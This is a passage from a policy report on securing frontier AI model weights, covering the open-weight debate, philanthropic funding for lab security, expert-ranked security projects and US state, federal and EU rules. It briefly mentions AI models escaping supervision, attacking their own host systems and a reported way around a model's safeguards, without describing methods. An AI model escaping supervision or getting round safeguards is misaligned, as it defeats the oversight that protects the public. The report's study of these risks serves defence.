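The letter argues that open-weight models let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training their own models, and that they create competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. The signatories accept that nobody can take back published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they oppose "premature restrictions" and argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

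They add that closed models are not inherently safe, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The risk of a breach is as much a reason for better lab security as for publishing weights.

Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, and some signatories use Chinese open-weight models themselves, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Axios found that a company's source of revenue can help predict its position. OpenAI and Google signed even though they mostly sell access to closed models, so revenue doesn't explain every signature. But signing a general statement commits them to little, and neither company promised to publish its best model.

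Meta went further in August, when it said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, 2026). But Zuckerberg has not committed to publishing everything. In 2024 he said that a significant change in AI's capabilities might make it unsafe to publish a model (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic refused to sign the letter. Sacks and others accused it of using safety to protect its business (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). In Anthropic's reply of July 27, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control. But he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable ones, such as those from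 startups and academia. He also doubted that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

### Guarding one model while others publish its equal

Securing a closed model does not stop anyone else from publishing theirs. This is a good reply to the charge that security serves incumbents and closed models, as long as labs tighten security voluntarily.

The reply fails once the law requires security. If every model above some level of capability must have SL4 protection, nobody can legally publish one, because published weights have no protection. If lawmakers exempted published models, a company could avoid the requirement by publishing its weights, which would also give them to the spies the law was meant to stop.

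Even without a law, the case for strict security conflicts with publishing equally dangerous models. Suppose a lab spends heavily to keep terrorists from stealing a model that could help them make a biological weapon, and another company then publishes an equally capable model with the same dangerous knowledge. The terrorists no longer need to steal anything. Either the danger is real and the second company shouldn't have published its model, or the first lab didn't need such strict security for that reason.

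Labs guard their models for several reasons, however, and not all of them count against publishing.

| Reason for guarding a model | Does it count against publishing an equal one? |
|---|---|
| Protecting the owner's sales and customers' data | No |
| Preventing tampering | No; a developer that publishes weights also needs to prevent tampering before release |
| Keeping a rival state from getting ahead | Partly; the rival gets the model, but so does everyone else |
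| Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists | Yes, even more strongly, because they all get the model at once |

Publishing a model does have one advantage over theft, since defenders get the model too. After the July attack, Hugging Face turned to open models because security restrictions on commercial closed models had blocked its requests to analyze the attack logs. A lab could solve this problem by giving trusted defenders access to a less restricted closed model, but a small company under attack may not have time to apply.

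The advantage depends on how quickly defenders can act. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days. In biology, Amodei argues, a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. The case against publishing a model is therefore stronger if it has dangerous biological abilities than if it is only good at finding software flaws.

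*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise that would let developers publish more capable models after showing that the models are safe. This would be better than a blanket rule but still harder on open-weight developers. If a test finds a dangerous ability, they have to weaken it in the model itself, while a closed lab can rely on monitoring its customers. Amodei mentions research on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

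The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warns that restricting access may favor large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities. A rule can be justified even if it helps incumbents, but its supporters should account for the harm from lost competition, including higher prices and fewer models for outside researchers to study. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

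People who expect open-weight models to stay within a few months of the frontier must therefore either accept that weight security would mostly just delay misuse by those months, or also support limits on publishing the most dangerous models. Those who reject such limits can still value lab security for that delay, for protection against tampering, or for slowing a rival state.

### Appeals to national security

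Companies can use the threat of foreign theft to ask for favors that have little to do with stopping it. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that officials and AI companies use rivalry with China as an argument against oversight. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race.

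Abiri's evidence that companies seek lighter regulation is strong, since OpenAI and Google asked for it in writing. The evidence that they seek subsidies is weaker. Anthropic warned the government that American developers might move abroad if they couldn't get enough energy. Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to share classified intelligence about threats. That would help them protect their property with public resources, but it might also prevent thefts that would harm the public.

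A strict security standard would be the opposite of Abiri's Regulation Sacrifice, because it would impose a new duty on the labs and slow them down. Abiri argues that fast, unregulated development makes countries less secure, and wants stronger regulation for that reason. Abiri's criticism therefore applies to a lab that cites Chinese spies to avoid oversight, but not to one that asks the government to check its defenses.

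Protection from foreign competitors is a more serious concern, and it arises most clearly with distillation. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his office regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Open-model advocates fear that this view could lead to restrictions on all open-weight models, including those that developers built independently. Critics also say that distillation is a normal part of AI development and that Anthropic is poorly placed to complain about it, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026)). The settlement makes Anthropic look inconsistent, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless.

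The two sides disagree less about distillation than the dispute suggests. The open letter defends it as a widely used technique, which Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found surprising. But the letter also says that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise legitimate concerns, and it recommends targeted legal and commercial measures. Amodei agrees. They still have to settle where ordinary use of a model's outputs ends and unlawful copying begins. Testing a model against a competitor's is very different from hiding behind intermediaries to collect billions of tokens, although both use the competitor's outputs.

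A ban on Chinese open-weight models would help American labs much more than it would improve security. Amodei concedes, against Anthropic's commercial interest, that a ban would shield these labs from competition without stopping misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The measures he supports, such as tighter controls on chip exports and distillation, would also hold back Chinese competitors, but they are much more clearly connected to his stated fear that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States.

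Another possible drawback is retaliation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

Appeals to national security can also backfire on the labs. In the summer of 2026 the White House raised concerns about a vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The resulting export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Open-weight companies appeal to national security too. Their letter on "American AI Leadership" argues that openness will extend the country's technological lead.

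### Judging the argument apart from the advocate

Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they sold it illegally. Economists call this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison helps explain how sincere people can promote a policy that enriches someone else. It does not show that the policy is wrong, since bootleggers would have profited from the bans however harmful alcohol was.

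Opponents of regulation have interests too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a prominent AI policy paper had 17 authors, five of whom had not disclosed their ties to for-profit companies. The five included a Meta vice president and cofounders of Databricks and Together AI. All three companies later signed the open letter.

An advocate's motive matters most when nobody else can check the evidence. If a lab says spies are attacking it but keeps the details secret, outsiders deciding how far to trust it have reason to consider what it stands to gain. Motive matters much less when anyone can examine the argument. For example, both Anthropic and the signatories of the open letter accept that published weights cannot be recalled.

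It is more useful to ask what a proposed policy would do for the labs, and how well it would serve its stated purpose.

| Policy | Commercial effect on American frontier labs | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring labs to secure their most dangerous closed models | Costs them money and speed | Directly reduces theft |
| Paying for security tools that any developer can use | Lowers costs for them and for smaller developers | Directly reduces theft |
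| Testing all highly capable models before release | Costs them something, but is harder on open-weight competitors | Reduces misuse, but not theft |
| Cracking down on industrial-scale distillation | Protects their sales | Closes a way around weight security |
| Banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models | Removes cheap competitors | Very little |

The charge of regulatory capture is most convincing against the ban and least convincing against a duty on labs to secure their own closed models. Advocates who want security without protecting incumbents can support that duty and shared tools while opposing the ban. They have to look at the details of rules on testing and distillation, especially whether the rules leave room for open-weight models that pass the tests and for developers who lawfully use other models' outputs.

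## What has philanthropy paid for, and what could more money buy?

Philanthropy has helped pay for early research on lab security, a draft standard for SL5 and some training. These probably account for less than a tenth of what the largest AI safety funder spends. More money could buy shared tools, long-term research and experienced people, but donors would achieve little by paying for protection that labs can afford themselves.

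### The grants so far

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Since April 2023, Coefficient Giving has given RAND at least $32 million in six gifts, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decided how to spend each of them.

None of the six gifts was specifically for lab security. The largest recent one went to a RAND center on technology and security policy (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*). Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* paid for a policy training program and a research fund. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* also supported RAND's graduate school and a center for research on China.

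| Purpose | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Date | For lab security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and policy training | RAND | Open Philanthropy | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Partly |
| Research and policy training | RAND | Open Philanthropy | $10.5 million | After April 2023 | Partly |
| Research and policy training | RAND | Open Philanthropy | $2.5 million | April 2024 | Partly |
| Emerging technology | RAND | Open Philanthropy | $5 million | 2024 | Partly |
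| Research | RAND's technology and security center | Open Philanthropy | $6 million | August 2024 | Partly |
| Research and policy training | RAND | Good Ventures | $2.5 million | May 2025 | Partly |
| Talent | Conjecture | Open Philanthropy | $223,134 | After May 2023 | Yes |
| Standards | SL5 Task Force | Coefficient Giving | Undisclosed | 2025 | Yes |
| Secure auditing | OpenMined | Open Philanthropy | $10.9 million | Date unclear | Partly |

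OpenMined's grant is for secure enclaves, which are parts of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. They could let an evaluator test a model without being able to copy it, so they protect weights mainly by making outside scrutiny safer.

Conjecture, an AI company, received its grant for a four-week, 20-person course on securing advanced AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Cybersecurity Bootcamp*. The grant works out to about $11,000 per place.

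The early research looks like money well spent. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists RAND's analysis of threats to model weights among the successes the foundation supported. Google DeepMind and the SL5 Task Force have built on RAND's levels. Even if all $32 million had gone into that work, it would be a small price for a scale that much of the field uses. However, RAND might have done some of the research without these gifts.

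Other funders have contributed less to lab security. The AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023, pools money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund is worth over $10 million, has made two rounds of grants and will spend the rest on urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research. Pooling money is a sensible way for labs to pay for work that none would do alone, but this fund is tiny, given that Anthropic alone takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes at its pace in the third quarter of 2026.

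The UK government's AI Security Institute opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025. It offers academics and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research that would not otherwise happen, including work on cyberattacks and misuse (AI Security Institute's *Grants*). A grant of that size could pay for a study of how to detect poisoned training data, but not for developing a new chip.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, directed over $1 million to five AI projects in early 2026. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists three grants for testing models and two for protecting and coordinating the institutions that use the tests. None was for lab security, although the article opens by discussing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

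### Who pays for the SL5 Task Force?

The SL5 Task Force started inside the Institute for Security and Technology, with support from Coefficient Giving. The institute's *2025 Annual Report* does not list the amount, but the larger of the two totals in the institute's 2025 accounts is $9.7 million. The institute also works on protecting schools and water utilities from hackers and on reducing nuclear risks, so the Task Force's share was probably a few million dollars at most.

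The institute's other donors that year included Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, the Future of Life Institute, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Meta. The last three build or host frontier models, so a strict standard would cost them money. The donor list doesn't show whether any of their gifts went to the Task Force.

The group has two tracks. Executives from labs, data centers, chip companies and government set its direction and identify obstacles. Engineers and researchers do the technical work in five subgroups, which cover machines, networks, software, supply chains and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology planned for them to map the ways an attacker could get in, work out where current security falls short of SL5 and build prototypes to fill the gaps. It also expected proposals for joint research with government agencies such as DARPA, the US military's research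 agency.

By the end of 2025, the Task Force had finished its draft standard, with 43 security requirements, and released free tools for exploring the US military rules that a lab could build on. That is a lot of work for what it probably cost, but the standard won't protect anything until a lab adopts it.

Thiergart now runs the effort, including the work on prototype data centers, as a "tech lab" called Security Level 5, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports ambitious technology projects, also lists the Task Force in its 2026 "AI for Security" program, without specifying what support it receives (*Lisa Thiergart*).

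### Security's share of the money

Coefficient Giving's figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI safety philanthropy goes to security. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, a total of $519 million, to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

The table includes the $16 million in RAND gifts from those years and the grants to OpenMined and Conjecture, assuming they were made in the same period. The middle row is based on guesses that a quarter of the RAND money supported lab security and that the Task Force received $3 million. The last row includes all of the RAND money and assumes the Task Force received the institute's entire $9.7 million.

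| What counts as security | Calculation ($ million) | Total | Share of $519 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined and Conjecture only | 10.9 + 0.2 | 11.1 | 2.1% |
| Those, plus a guess at the security part of the rest | 11.1 + 4.0 + 3.0 | 18.1 | 3.5% |
| Every dollar that might count | 11.1 + 16.0 + 9.7 | 36.8 | 7.1% |

The true share could be higher, because Coefficient Giving makes hundreds of grants a year, not all of them public, and some that aren't counted here may serve security. It could also be lower than the share in the first row, because OpenMined's enclaves are meant for auditing as much as for preventing theft.

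Security will need much larger grants to keep its share of funding. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, so a 3.5 percent share would be at least $35 million. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization. That is more than four times the highest estimate above for two years of security grants. Coefficient Giving also recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI. Redwood's work on controlling untrusted models overlaps with security, but it is not mainly about preventing theft.

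Other foundations are growing too. The figures in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million of AI safety giving in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting.

Companies spend their own money on security, so its small share of philanthropy doesn't show that it is neglected. If Anthropic had spent 1 percent of its revenue on security in the third quarter of 2026, it would have spent $170 million. Commercial investors also back companies that sell security to labs and other businesses. Theorem, which develops tools for proving that AI-written code is correct, began as a research nonprofit with Coefficient Giving's support and is now a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator. This suggests that donors are most useful before there is a product to sell.

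### Paying for people

Money may not be the main limit on philanthropic security work. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is its own staff time, and it thinks AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. The shortage is worse in security, where, according to Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator*, few people who worry about catastrophic AI risk have the necessary experience.

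Navigators is an attempt to find them. It pays people to spend six months to two years studying a neglected problem and planning an organization to solve it. Salaries roughly match participants' previous pay, up to a generous cap. The first group focuses on AI security, including theft, tampering, misuse of models outside a lab's control, and what to do if a model escapes supervision. Ideally, each participant or team ends by asking for a large grant, such as $10 million or more.

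The foundation could not fill one security job in 2019. It is now looking for people who could each run an organization, preferably with experience in intelligence work, security at a frontier lab, or building highly secure facilities.

The Task Force's training stream at MATS has a similar aim. Applicants must have led a project and have at least three years of experience in security engineering, infrastructure engineering or comparable work. Beginners have other options. For example, *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* lists information security among the fields in which individuals and organizations can apply for funding.

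At the price of Conjecture's course, $10 million would pay for about 45 courses with 900 places in total. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser thought the field might need more than 75 specialists within ten years, so even if it now needs several times as many, 900 beginners would probably be too many. Four weeks of teaching also can't replace years of defending a network against spies. A donor who has to choose should generally fund a few experienced leaders rather than another large introductory program.

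Philanthropic funding for training partly subsidizes the labs, which hire many of the graduates. But a lab that trains someone may lose them to a competitor, so each lab has a reason to train too few people. That is a good argument for outside funding, especially for training people who go on to work on standards or tools that every lab can use.

### What the experts ranked

*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 study by Gekker and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to choose among security projects. More than 20 experts took part.

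The researchers interviewed five senior people and used the results to draw up about 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met for a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5. Another seven experts estimated how much effort each would take. Finally, two researchers counted the existing efforts on each project, going back about five years. The cost-effectiveness score is

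average importance ÷ [average effort × (existing efforts + 1)]

The last term assumes that everyone working on a project contributes equally. If three groups are already working on a project, a fourth group gets credit for a quarter of the project's value.

| Rank | Most important | Score | Most cost-effective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | Hub of security tools and guidance | 2.29 |
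| 2 | Sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports | 46.75 | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 1.27 |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | 46.00 | Plans for responding to incidents | 1.00 |
| 4 | Hardware that keeps data encrypted while in use | 42.73 | Risk management for AI agents | 0.84 |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | Study of how AI might attack its own host systems | 0.65 |
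| 6 | Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | Sharing of incident reports | 0.59 |
| 7 | Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | Technical security standards | 0.54 |
| 8 | Tamper-proof module for weights | 35.54 | Analysis of how AI hacking affects society | 0.53 |
| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | 35.20 | Agreed definitions of key terms | 0.51 |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | 33.14 | Government background checks for lab staff | 0.48 |

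The two lists barely overlap because the most important projects are very difficult or already have many people working on them. The experts rated a deterrence strategy more than five times as important as the resource hub, which scored 8.75. But the formula divides the strategy's importance by about 260 and the hub's by about 4, so the hub's cost-effectiveness score is nearly 13 times as high. A small team could start the hub, while the strategy needs agreement among several government departments.

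Auditing methods scored 1.74, which would have put them second on the cost-effectiveness list, but Gekker and colleagues left them out because they were already on the importance list. They are a good starting point for anyone looking for a project that did well on both measures.

The exact order means little, especially near the top of the importance list. Before averaging, the researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, respectively. If one of the 14 experts changed a rating from 4 to 5, the project's average would rise by at least 6 points, more than the gap between first and fifth place. The experts also disagreed more than usual about the project at the top of each list.

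"Cost" in this study means effort and difficulty of coordination, not dollars, so the second list is a poor guide for a foundation with more money than staff. Such a funder might prefer one expensive project with a capable leader to ten cheap ones that each need supervision. A tamper-proof module for weights scores only 0.03, but it would suit a patient donor with tens of millions of dollars if a chipmaker would cooperate.

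Some of the researchers could profit from the study's results. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits, and two of those three are co-founders who own shares. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another researcher co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that monitors AI agents, and the study recommends several projects on controlling agents. To limit bias, RAND had reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations check whether the method favored these companies. The conflict matters less for the top-ranked project, the resource hub, than for the second-ranked one, because the hub doesn't obviously benefit either company.

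The study ranks projects within AI security but does not compare them with alignment research or governance, so a donor can use it to choose a security project but not to decide whether to fund security at all. It also defines AI security broadly, and some of its projects, such as AI that writes safer code, would protect software in general much more than a lab's weights.

### Which projects suit donors?

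Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two to three years using private money. SL5 would take at least five years and need active government support. Donors therefore have little reason to pay for a lab's login systems, guards or network monitoring. Labs that are slow to reach SL4 are probably unwilling to accept the cost and delay, and a grant that covers only the cost won't change their minds.

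This also applies to foundations with ties to a lab. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, and cybersecurity is one of its interests. It would do more good by paying for tools that every developer can use than by paying for OpenAI's own defenses.

The resource hub is an easy choice for a small donor. It could start with one or two curators, costing perhaps half a million dollars a year. Gekker and colleagues recommend expanding it only if people use it. Auditing methods and red-teaming specifications also suit philanthropy, because labs, insurers and regulators could rely on them. The funder should make sure that the people who write them don't also sell the audits.

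Deterrence is mostly a job for governments, since only they can threaten sanctions. But think tanks can study which responses would be proportionate and what existing law allows. Such research is cheap and could make it easier for officials to act. Gekker and colleagues warn that a badly worded public threat could draw attention to how valuable and vulnerable the labs are.

Early hardware research is harder to fund well. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* identifies neglected attacks that work out a chip's secrets by measuring its electromagnetic emissions or power use. Today's AI hardware probably has weak defenses against them, and independent researchers struggle to study it because the designs are secret. A grant to a university would achieve more if a chipmaker also gave the researchers access. Several suppliers share responsibility for some other defenses, so none has much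 reason to pay for the research. Foresight Institute's *Security technologies for securing AI systems* is one source of smaller grants for this kind of exploratory work.

Standards need several funders. Coefficient Giving notes that policy groups often want most of their money to come from other funders, to protect their credibility. In 2025 it thought it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next ones Good Ventures would fund. That estimate covers all AI safety, and Coefficient Giving wants more donors. But the case for outside funding is plausible for the SL5 standard, which has to persuade competing labs and a government.

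The prototype SL5 data center is probably the most expensive of these projects, and labs will benefit from it directly. Donors should ask labs to share the cost, and should fund the project only if it publishes whatever would not help an attacker. The project plans to measure how working on an isolated network affects researchers' productivity. Publishing the result would replace some of the guesswork about how much strict security slows alignment research.

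## What has the safety community won in government policy?

The safety community has helped win disclosure rules and perhaps some offers of government help, but it has not won an American law requiring every frontier lab to be able to stop a given class of attacker. Its influence is best documented for measures drafted before 2026. In the federal measures of 2026, its requests overlap so much with those of the labs and politicians worried about China that it is hard to tell who persuaded whom.

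### What became of the 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more joined later. One commitment was to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats to protect unreleased model weights. It didn't specify which attackers companies had to be able to stop, and there was no penalty for breaking it.

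Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on what they had made public. The average was 53 percent across all the commitments but only 17 percent on weight security, where 11 companies scored zero. Those 11 had disclosed nothing the researchers could credit, though they may still have had good defenses. But a promise that outsiders can't check gives a company little reason to spend more than it otherwise would.

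President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 legally required companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to tell the government what physical and cybersecurity measures protected the training process and the weights. It did not require those measures to meet any standard. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

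A Biden export rule published that same January came closer to requiring real protection. It would have made companies secure the weights of the most advanced closed models when storing them abroad. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

### The AI Action Plan and the sprint to SL5

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still addressed security, but in a milder form that placed no requirements on the labs. It directed agencies to work with leading developers on protection against hackers and insiders, write standards for high-security data centers for military and intelligence work, and set up a center where companies and agencies could share information about threats.

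Before the plan came out, The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* had called for such a center, along with classified briefings for labs and voluntary guidelines on protecting internal models. But it also mentions that a bipartisan Senate group had already endorsed the center, so the piece may not be why the plan included it.

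Nevo's proposal for a national sprint is much more ambitious. Nevo wants the White House to lead a two-to-three-year program covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Government agencies would study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, then build small prototypes that could run models but not train them. In an emergency, a prototype could also house a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and public-private partnerships would run them, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

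The sprint aims for what Nevo calls "optionality", which means having the tools for SL5 ready without yet making anyone use them. This is politically shrewd because it doesn't slow any lab down, which leaves the labs little to oppose. It also postpones the hardest decision, since Nevo leaves open whether labs would later adopt the tools voluntarily, for a reward or under a legal requirement.

Parts of the proposal resemble the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, 2026.

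| Nevo's proposal | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| A program led from the White House, aiming for the option of SL5 | Partnerships between several agencies and willing companies, with no security level named |
| Attacks every three months by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA on important AI systems, with rapid repairs required | Joint red-teaming exercises may be part of a partnership |
| Government-designed screening for staff with sensitive access | Help with vetting may be part of a partnership |
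| Public research on secure hardware and software | Joint research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone" may be part of a partnership |
| Prototype SL5 data centers, then full-scale ones | A roadmap that should include high-security computing sites for national security work, if Congress provides the money |

The memorandum gave agencies 120 days, until October 3, to develop the partnerships. Government help with vetting would be especially useful, since the draft SL5 standard leaves open whether a private company can screen its staff well enough alone. But a lab can decline if it finds the precautions too disruptive. The reviews reported in December still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, though two months is too short a time to judge the partnerships.

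### What state and European law requires

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws for frontier developers. Each relies mainly on making companies explain their own precautions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights. The law discourages false promises, because a developer that promises to stop criminal gangs and fails to do so has broken it. It may also encourage vague promises, since a developer that promises little can still comply.

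New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. It requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also applies from January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

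SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model and used it for research.

European law is stricter. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which sets out the details. Signatories must state which attackers their defenses should stop, and must include insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. They must also put suitable defenses in place and report a serious breach within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

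A March 2025 draft of the code would have required security of at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final version dropped the reference to RAND but still called for protection against roughly the same attackers.

The code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, on the argument that protecting a model achieves little once an equally capable one is public. This could exempt many models. In October 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than every closed model except one. If regulators had used that index alone, the code would have exempted every closed model but that one. A fuller comparison would probably exempt fewer, because a closed model can be more capable in hacking or biology while scoring lower overall.

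| Rule | When it applies | What it requires for weights | A given level of protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Publish a framework; undergo independent audits | No |
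| EU AI Act and code of practice | Since August 2025 | Defend against insiders and non-state attackers | Partly; companies choose how, and whether to aim higher |

None of these rules requires a lab to stop a top state's intelligence service, the threat labs have the least commercial reason to guard against.

### Voluntary reviews and an export letter

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft, but most of it is about defending computers outside the AI labs against AI. The NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

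The order does not require labs to protect their weights, and it states that it does not authorize a licensing scheme. Its only security conditions for these models concern the government's access to them. Even the voluntary review met resistance. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow product releases.

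The Congressional Research Service points out that major developers may decline to take part in the review, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The review could therefore give spies a new target without making the developers' own systems more secure.

The government also showed that it could compel a company to act. Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos and Fable models or transfer them to foreigners, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls this the first direct use of US export controls on model weights. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. On June 26 the department let about 100 trusted companies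 and federal agencies use Mythos again, and four days later it lifted the controls.

The letter is a poor example of a win for lab security, because it responded to a reported way around the models' safeguards, not to any risk of theft. But it shows that officials can restrict access to weights within days, without a new law. They could conceivably use the same power to require better security as a condition of a license. Such a blunt order also disrupts a lab's work, since it can abruptly cut off staff who maintain the lab's defenses.

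### What Congress has proposed

The most important bill for lab security is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their weights. It would go further than SB 53 in three respects.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. The requirements could set a real standard, such as SL3 for some models, or just list topics that each company has to discuss, depending largely on who held the office.

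The bill would also require every large developer to have a yearly outside audit of whether it had followed its own framework. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside organization to judge at least twice a year whether the framework was good enough. However, the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage from causes such as weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control, so a rival state using stolen weights to catch up in AI research might not count.

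Finally, developers would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, whether or not anyone was hurt. The reports would be confidential, and the public would see only anonymous totals. The requirement would let the government respond to a theft, but labs would have less reason to fear for their reputations than under public disclosure. It also wouldn't help with thefts that a lab never discovers.

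The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. At Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million is about half a percent of a day's revenue. If strict security cost a lab 5 percent of revenue by slowing research, paying one fine every day would be far cheaper than complying. The threat of a court order might matter more than the fines.

Some developers could avoid most of these duties, because a company counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. A well-funded lab that kept its models for internal research and sold almost nothing would have to report a theft but not publish a framework, even if its weights were among the most valuable in the world.

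The bill would override parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the bill, warns that the bill's own rules might not survive legal review. It also criticizes the bill for dropping whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. An employee could use the new confidential channel to report that a lab had left its weights exposed, but the bill would add no protection against being fired for doing so.

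That earlier draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, came from Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already faced considerable pushback over the draft's plan to override state laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

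Other bills deal with narrower parts of the problem:

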